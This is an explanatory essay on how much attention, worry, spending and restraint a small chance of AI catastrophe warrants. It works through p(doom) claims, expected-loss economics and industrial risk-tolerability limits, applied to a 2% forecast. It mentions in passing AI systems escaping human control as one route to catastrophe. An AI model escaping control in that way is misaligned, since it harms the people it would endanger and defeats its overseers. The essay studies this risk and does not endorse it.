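# How Much Concern a Small Chance of Catastrophe Deserves

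## What "concern" and a stated probability mean

For some years, researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) have estimated the probability that it will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. They call this estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The figures run from below 1% to nearly 100%, and the people who state them seldom say how much anyone should worry, spend or hold back as a result. The general question of how much concern a small chance of catastrophe deserves reached a mass audience in September 2026, but economists, safety regulators and philosophers have long had their own answers to it.

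On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (which works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) printed both posts and commented that such warnings were impossible to appraise, but that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

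Many of those people did not know how to respond to the number. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", and described a friend, an arts reporter, who asked a group chat what to do about the impending apocalypse. Coxon's main appeal was to fellow researchers at the AI companies, so it gave the friend little guidance. Other commentators gave conflicting answers. Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that people who believe such odds have an obligation to stop developing AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and that it distracts from what is really going on. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all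 by 2030* (2026), a columnist wondered whether to invest in a pension.

### Four kinds of concern

The word "concern" causes some of the confusion because it covers at least four things. Attention is the notice people take of a risk. Worry is the feeling. Spending is the money, labour and time they put into reducing the risk. Restraint is what they refrain from doing because of it. A person or an institution can have enough of one and far too little of another.

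Attention is the easiest kind of concern to measure and perhaps the worst guide to the other kinds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. Nobody supposes that the danger grew a hundredfold between February and Coxon's post in September. Lichtenberg points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's post is not evidence for or against its warning. Attention is also scarce. Harford (2026), in *The problem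 with P(doom)*, complains that talk of AI doom has crowded out discussion of nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises, and that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are busy with another.

How much people worry about a catastrophe often doesn't match how likely they think it is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) admits to not knowing how much worry the matter deserves. Gowers describes worrying for years about climate change instead, and deliberately avoiding the literature on AI risk for fear that it would bring moral responsibilities that were more comfortable not to have. Gowers's low worry about AI therefore didn't reflect a judgment of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, observed that people who do worry about AI catastrophe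 rarely react in proportion to what they believe, and that many others suppress the thought.

Yet Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, though he did not share the alarm of its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, who was giving up mathematical research for the cause. Gowers was committing more time to the risk than his level of worry would suggest. People also act on risks without worrying about them in ordinary life. An airline pilot who runs through a checklist before every take-off devotes a good deal of time and restraint to the risk of a crash, but doesn't have to be afraid of one.

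Coxon complained about a lack of restraint. According to Coxon, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as careful. If Coxon is right, telling Anthropic's researchers to worry more would achieve nothing, because they already worry. Coxon did show restraint, resigning two months before any of Coxon's Anthropic equity would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The charge that someone has "too little concern" about AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the person lacks worry or restraint.

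### What a probability leaves open

The same probability can call for different responses, depending on the stakes and the alternatives. A 2% chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella, but a 2% chance that an aircraft will crash is enough reason not to board it. A patient who would otherwise die within the year may reasonably accept a 2% chance of dying in an operation.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes a standard formula for risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E (exposure) is the value of what lies in its path, and V is the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. A p(doom) combines some of these factors and leaves out the rest. Even the full product measures only the size of the danger, not what people gain from the activity, what protection would cost, or who agreed to run the risk.

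People also mean different things by a percentage. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand in AI labs for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but the public interprets it as it would the same figure from an aircraft maker. Almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

An accurate number can also be little help in deciding what to do. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfect, but it was of little help because the firm needed to know whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a 10% estimate doesn't distinguish a danger that comes mainly from terrorists with AI-designed pathogens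 from one that comes mainly from AI systems that escape control, and the two call for different spending and restraint.

Each kind of concern depends on different facts besides the probability. More spending makes sense only if there is something useful to buy. Restraint matters most for those whose own conduct creates the danger, such as a company deciding whether to train a model. For a private citizen with no influence over AI, a high probability may justify a vote or a letter to a legislator but very little worry, since worrying doesn't reduce the danger. The right amount of attention depends on what else needs watching.

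### Reading a stated probability

A stated probability is a numerical chance of a defined event by a defined date. Four things have to be clear before anyone can judge one.

A forecast needs a clearly defined event. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that experts often escape being wrong by staying vague. Harford describes the remedy, which is to tie the forecast to something observable and set a deadline. Much talk of p(doom) doesn't even define the event. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The event can also change when a forecast is repeated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute's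 *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction. Even within a single group, answers can shift with the wording of the question. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers whose typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when the question mentioned humanity losing control of AI systems. Loss of control is only one route to such an outcome, so the second probability cannot really be higher than the first.

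The time horizon is misreported just as easily. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Both Shendruk and the Irish Times headline give 2030, perhaps through confusion with Coxon's "end of the decade". A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, but over the 4.3 years that remained until the end of 2030, it is about 2.4% a year.

Then there is the condition, what the forecaster takes for granted. Hubinger's figure concerns future systems that improve themselves, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports Hubinger's view that present models pose a low risk. Conditions were explicit in a survey of 272 experts that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. If nobody acts to reduce them, the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe, according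 to the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers took part. With pragmatic precautions the count fell to five. (The bar for "catastrophe" was also far lower than extinction: a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.)

The drop from 18 to five bears on the last point, whether a number describes the total risk or the part that action can change. Spending should depend on the part that action can change, because a large risk that nobody can reduce may be a reason for grief but not for spending. Gowers reckons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, that holds whether the total risk is 1% or 30%.

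### The test case

The test case from here on is a forecast of a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050, which is precise enough to test any account of how much concern is due. It comes from one of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of AI experts, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as one that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median expert gave it a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

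The stated probability depends heavily on which event is being forecast. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The 2% covers extinction and lesser disasters that pass the 10% mark, and excludes a future in which people permanently lose control of AI but survive.

Dividing the 2% by the roughly 24.5 years between the survey and the end of 2050 gives an annual risk of about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200. The exact formula for a constant yearly risk, 1 − 0.98^(1/24.5), rounds to the same figure. The experts' estimates for other dates suggest that spreading the risk evenly is roughly right. Their 0.3% by 2030 is about 0.07% a year, and the remaining 1.7% by 2050 is about 0.085% a year.

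A catastrophe of this kind kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a 2% chance of one gives the average person at least a 0.2% chance of dying in it. That is 1 in 500 over the whole period, or about 1 in 12,000 a year. In a world of just over eight billion people, it amounts to at least 16 million expected deaths.

Both results are minimums. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, expected deaths would be ten times higher, above 160 million, and each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,200. The expected number of deaths is an average of two very different outcomes and matches neither. There is a 98% chance that the catastrophe does not happen and a 2% chance that it kills at least 800 million people.

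The 2% carries no condition about the speed of AI progress, but the institute also asked for forecasts that did. In its slow scenario AI is by 2030 a capable assistant to human workers; in its rapid one AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The same arithmetic gives:

| Assumption about AI progress to 2030 | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Chance per year | Average person's yearly risk, at least | Expected deaths, at least |
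|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 0.04% | 1 in 24,500 | 8 million |
| None (the test case) | 2% | 0.08% | 1 in 12,000 | 16 million |
| Rapid | 5% | 0.2% | 1 in 4,900 | 40 million |

Applying the same steps to Hubinger's estimate gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 100 for everyone alive, more than a hundred times the risk in the test case. This comparison doesn't show which estimate deserves more trust.

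Some of the forecasters behind the 2% expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before the death toll could reach 10% of humanity, so they had already factored other people's concern into their estimates. A government that relaxed because the chance is only 2% would remove one of the reasons it is so low.

Six standards offer a way from these figures to a judgement of how much concern is enough.

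- Judged by expected loss, concern should be in proportion to the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which here means at least 16 million deaths.
- Regulators who set limits on tolerable risk forbid an activity once the probability of harm passes a fixed level, and many of their frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.
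- The precautionary principle requires protection against serious harm before anyone has shown the harm to be likely, so it relies least on the 2% being right.
- People who discount tiny probabilities hold that some chances are too small to bother with, and they have to say whether 1 in 12,000 a year is one of them.
- If those who create a risk owe duties to those who bear it, then consent and fairness count as well as the number of expected deaths.
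- Priority for likelier and nearer harms, the position associated with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, would put the damage that AI is already doing, or will probably do soon, ahead of a remote catastrophe.

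## Concern in proportion to expected loss

Economists who judge a danger by its expected loss recommend spending to reduce it until the last dollar prevents a dollar's worth of expected harm. Spending is too low if the last dollar prevents two dollars' worth, and if it prevents only fifty cents' worth, that dollar would do more good elsewhere.

One advantage of this rule is that it tells people how much to spend, whereas most argument about AI risk stops at whether to worry. The rule uses the probability itself, so nobody has to settle whether 2% is high or low. And a government that applies it to every danger saves as many lives as its budget allows. Suppose a transport ministry will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death on the roads, while the same government turns down measures against an AI catastrophe that cost $1 million per expected death prevented. Moving $10 million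 from roads to AI would then lead to one more expected death on the roads and prevent ten from AI. Anyone who defends the existing split has to explain why ten deaths from one cause matter less than one death from another. The rule also guards against panic, since it limits how much should be spent on a frightening risk.

Concern about a catastrophe matters only if it leads someone to act. Restraint should also be in proportion to the expected loss, because delaying a dangerous technology postpones its benefits, which for AI may be very large.

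### The price of a small risk

Economists weigh deaths against dollars using the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will pay for many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for dying.

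Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways researchers estimate the value of a statistical life. They ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they observe what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

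These studies often concern a risk of around 1 in 10,000 a year. In the test case, the average person's yearly risk is at least 1 in 12,000, so the method applies with little extrapolation. Although the catastrophe would be unprecedented, the risk to each person is of an ordinary size.

At $10 million per life, removing a 0.2% chance of death is worth $20,000 to the average American, or about a quarter of annual GDP per person. But no proposed measure would remove the whole risk, and the rule is to compare a measure's cost only with the value of the part it removes.

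We can put a dollar value on each increment of risk in the test case. The figures below assume 330 million Americans, a value of $10 million per life, and a death toll of a tenth of humanity, the smallest that counts as a catastrophe. They do not discount future benefits.

| Spending lowers the 2% chance to | Worth to the average American | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98% | $200 | $66 billion |
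| 1.9% | $1,000 | $330 billion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 0% | $20,000 | $6.6 trillion |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, every sum would be ten times larger.

### Jones's calculation

The best-known attempt to apply the rule to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The paper starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. The test case's 0.2% is two thirds of that risk. Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows how large a loss a rich country will tolerate rather than how much it should spend.

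The model has one representative person with an income y, who divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period AI may kill everyone, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. If it doesn't, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value V, discounted by a factor β because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

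u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. At the best choice, the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less equals the gain from a slightly better chance of survival, or u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption: $10 million divided by average American consumption of $56,000 a year is about 180.

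Jones then uses numbers meant to be cautious. He assumes that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1% over two decades, and that life is worth 180 years of consumption. Since 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal. The person in the model is entirely selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

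The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with an assumption about how the risk shrinks as spending grows. In the baseline, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This amount is much higher than 1.8% mainly because a 1% rise in spending now cuts the risk by 0.275% of its level instead of 0.01%. The optimal amount rises to 23.2% of GDP if the initial risk is 2%, and falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

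Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The right amount to spend is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. If the product is below one, nothing should be spent. In the baseline, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if money were five times less effective, or to 0.3 if the extinction risk were 0.1%. In both of these cases the right amount is zero, even though people value staying alive as much as they do in the baseline.

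### The test case in the formula

The short formula gives 0.01 × 0.2% × 180 = 0.36% of GDP when the test case's 0.2% replaces Jones's 1%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so 0.36% is about $110 billion a year. But the full model gives zero when its other baseline values are unchanged. Jones's test comes to 0.6, or about 0.85 without the simplifying approximation.

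The two answers differ because the short formula and the full model treat the first dollars differently. The short formula keeps effectiveness at 0.01 however little is being spent, which implies that the earliest spending is enormously productive. In the full model, the first dollar has only a modest effect. A small change in that model would raise optimal spending from zero to about 1% of GDP, if spending a year's GDP removed 60% of the removable risk instead of 50%.

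A bigger problem with Jones's percentages appears when they are converted to dollars. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs the average American about $88,000. In return, the chance of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. By the economists' own rule, the spending is not worthwhile. The cause seems to be that the spending covers ten years, while the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times more valuable relative to the spending than it should. With the units matched, even the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the optimal amount is zero.

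The short formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8% and 0.36% make sense as shares of one year's income, paid once over the whole period. For the test case, that is $200 per American, or $66 billion in total, rather than $110 billion every year.

This weakens Jones's headline numbers more than the case for spending. The baseline is very pessimistic, since it supposes that spending the entire output of the United States for a year, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could still be true if the first few billion dollars reduce the risk much more than the model assumes.

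### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley start with specific measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on making AI systems do what people intend. They estimate that the whole package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

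Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, with all costs assumed to come at the start of the decade and all benefits at the end, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the estimates that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

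Many writers on existential risk argue from the huge number of people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is too demanding for a democracy to act on, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk. They also show that the argument isn't needed, because about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion.

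The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Their case on pandemics is better supported, because pandemics have a historical record to calculate from and AI has no comparable one. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly 1% chance of another by a fifth is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

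The package is harder to justify in the test case, because a catastrophe at the threshold would kill a tenth of humanity rather than five ninths. On the most conservative assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about $117 billion to Americans, well short of the $400 billion cost. On the more realistic assumptions, it is worth about $1.4 trillion, or three and a half times the cost.

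Only a small part of the bill is for AI, however. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. If removing each hundredth of the risk is worth $66 billion, that spending pays for itself by lowering the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.997%. Someone who thinks $10 billion is too much has to believe that a decade of safety work would lower the chance by less than 3 in 100,000, or would backfire. The expected-loss standard gives a fairly clear answer for sums of this size. It is much less clear for hundreds of billions, where the answer depends on how quickly the returns fall off, and nobody has good evidence on that.

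### Whether the expected loss is a number at all

All of this assumes that the expected loss is a definite quantity. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes it isn't, using global warming as the example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). From 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, plus an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, Weitzman derived a chance of about 5% that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and about 1% that it warms by more than 20°C. Weitzman called these estimates "wildly uncertain", and the argument depends on that uncertainty.

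On a bell curve, the probability of an outcome falls so fast as the outcome becomes more extreme that the far end, called a thin tail, hardly affects the average. But the tail is thin only for someone who knows how wide the curve is. People who have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations must allow for the chance that it is wider than it looks, which gives them a curve with a fat tail, where the probability of a disaster falls much more slowly as the disaster grows. Each further loss also does more harm as people approach destitution, and in Weitzman's equations this harm grows exponentially. Because the harm grows faster than the probability falls, people would give up any amount today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, however many observations they had. Weitzman named this result the dismal theorem.

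A finite answer requires a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman sets one using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If civilisation is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the worst case is a fall to 1% of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 times, to 0.1%. The recommended policy can depend heavily on this figure, and nobody knows what it should be.

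William Nordhaus, the economist whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied in a 2009 paper, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a later draft (Nordhaus, 2010), explains why at length. One reason is that the theorem treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, and no society behaves like that. If ruin is extremely bad but not infinitely so, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

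A fat tail also isn't enough by itself. It has to be very fat, or people have to be very averse to risk. Nordhaus looked at collapses in national output in 188 countries since 1950 and found that, with a tail of roughly the shape they suggest, an infinite result would need a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4. Weitzman's own illustration uses 2. (Whether past wars and depressions are a good guide to an unprecedented catastrophe is open to doubt, and Nordhaus offers them only as an analogy.)

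Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, even an infinite expected loss from asteroids would have no bearing on what to do. This is the distinction between the total risk and the part that can be removed. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", a real case in which the extreme outcomes outweigh everything else, but that analysts should keep looking for one.

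Weitzman had already answered the earlier criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), without relying on an infinite expected loss. Nordhaus's climate models used the same kind of utility function he was now objecting to. Weitzman argued that if changing this function changes the results so drastically, the standard models also depend on guesses about extreme damage. Cutting off the tail of the probability distribution makes the expected loss finite, but it remains large, and its size depends on where the tail is cut.

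Nordhaus seems right about the infinity and Weitzman about the fragility. For AI, the expected loss is finite if only people now alive count, because no catastrophe can kill more than all of them. The expected deaths in the test case are between 16 million and about 160 million, and the worst outcomes strongly affect where the figure falls in that range. If a tenth of the 2% is a chance of extinction and the rest is a chance of disasters that kill 10% of humanity, extinction accounts for more than half of the expected deaths. So anyone who uses this standard needs a forecast of how the 2% divides between bad and worse outcomes, as well as the 2% itself. Counting future generations would raise the maximum expected loss enormously.

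### Several catastrophes at once

Humanity also faces pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and pays for protection against all of them out of the same income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that assessing these dangers one at a time can give the wrong answer even when every probability and cost is correct.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to happen unless someone prevents them. Each would cut consumption in half. If there were only one, society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. When both threaten, it would give up 40% to avert either one, because the other would leave people poorer and make whatever they could save more valuable. Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Judged separately, both projects pass a cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But averting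 both is worth only 60% in total, rather than 80%. Once society has paid to avert the first, averting the second is worth just 33% of what remains, which is less than its cost. The best policy is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

Starting with the worst danger and working down the list can lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which averting the first is best if society can avert only one, but the best policy overall is to avert the other two and not the first.

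Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to rough figures for seven real dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost. Yet with a moderate aversion to risk, society should avert all of them except climate change and earthquakes. With a stronger aversion, it should avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. AI is not on the list, but the test case would fit there. By Martin and Pindyck's conversion, the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as losing at least half of all consumption.

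The ordinary rule still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, so a government can safely judge it on its own merits. But before starting a programme that took 15.8% of GDP, a government would have to work out what else it could no longer afford, including protection against pandemics and nuclear war.

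## Limits on tolerable risk

The expected-loss rule permits any danger, however great, if the activity's benefits are large enough and nobody can reduce the danger cheaply. Safety regulators in many industries also set a maximum probability of harm, called a tolerability limit. Even when a risk is below the limit, they require operators to reduce it as far as is reasonable. By this standard, a company shows enough concern if it meets the limit and then takes every reasonable precaution.

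A limit makes it quick to decide whether a risk is tolerable, since the risk is either above the limit or below it. How useful that decision is depends on how the regulator chose the limit.

### How regulators chose their numbers

*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American nuclear power pioneer Chauncey Starr, was the best-known early attempt to base such limits on evidence. The question behind it became famous as "how safe is safe enough?" Starr assumed that society had already reached, by trial and error, a rough balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so accident statistics would show what risks people accept. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits in dollars and found that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. The accepted risk also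 rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

The standard for judging chosen risks seemed to be the death rate from disease, about 1 in 100 a year. The matching figure for imposed risks would be a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people approve of the risks they live with. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking a group of Oregon residents about 30 activities and technologies, and the residents generally thought the existing risks were too high. The sample was small, but the result suggests that accident statistics show how much risk people put up with, which may be more than they think right.

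British regulators used similar statistics and some judgement of their own. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), which revised its first response to that recommendation, explains how it chose those levels.

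Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set its limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE divided that limit by ten for the public, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year and happened to match the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident. It called a risk of 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". That is about the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't lead people to change how they live.

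Only the limit for workers comes fairly directly from data. Nothing in HSE's reasoning shows that the public's limit should be ten times lower rather than five or fifty times. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into the Hinkley Point C power station, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it.

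Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is the expected-loss rule weighted towards safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the bands to other hazards in 2001, valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, but HSE could expect an operator to spend more than that. Risks below 1 in a million are "broadly acceptable", though operators must still take easy precautions against them.

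The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started instead from the risks that people near a power station already face. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. At American death rates of the time, these limits came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the commission also looked at coal, nuclear power's main competitor.

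Aviation has the most famous limit, one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators began with records showing about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by failures in the aircraft's own systems. They therefore decided that such failures in a new aircraft should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could bring it down, an admittedly arbitrary number, and divided the allowance equally among them. The one in a billion therefore applies to each type of failure, and the total allowance is a hundred times larger.

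### Accidents that kill many people

These limits protect individuals, and regulators have separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE first looked at Canvey Island, a cluster of fuel and chemical plants on the Thames, where the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 after safety improvements. It also considered the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a flood overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. From these cases HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk society would tolerate for a major disaster it could hardly avoid. Society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had a choice, as with nuclear power.

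By 2001 the rule was more precise. Ministers had judged the risk at Canvey to be just tolerable, and HSE used that judgement to set a general limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance that a single industrial site has an accident killing 50 or more people.

For larger accidents, regulators often set the limit as a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. In the simplest version, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Dutch guidelines have required it to be a hundred times rarer.

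National limits vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Differences between the activities are unlikely to explain a hundred-thousandfold gap, which suggests that much of the choice was convention.

### The test case against the limits

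The 2% forecast implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,200 for the catastrophe and a yearly risk of at least 1 in 12,000 for the average person. The last row of the table extends the simplest British line from 50 deaths to 800 million.

| Limit | Highest yearly chance allowed | Test case | Test case as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 0.8 |
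| The same, for a new UK nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 8 |
| "Broadly acceptable" risk of death, UK | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 12,000 | 80 |
| Accident killing 50 or more, UK | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 4 |
| Accident killing 1,000, Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,200 | 800,000 |
| Accident killing 800 million, UK line extended | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 1,200 | 65 million |

The test case carries a yearly risk of death of 82 in a million, which just meets the main British limit for individuals. This is about the same as the risk of dying at work in British farming and forestry in 1999–2000, which HSE puts at 1 in 13,000, except that it falls on everyone, including children. It is well above the limit for new houses near a chemical plant, which HSE advises against building if the residents' yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million.

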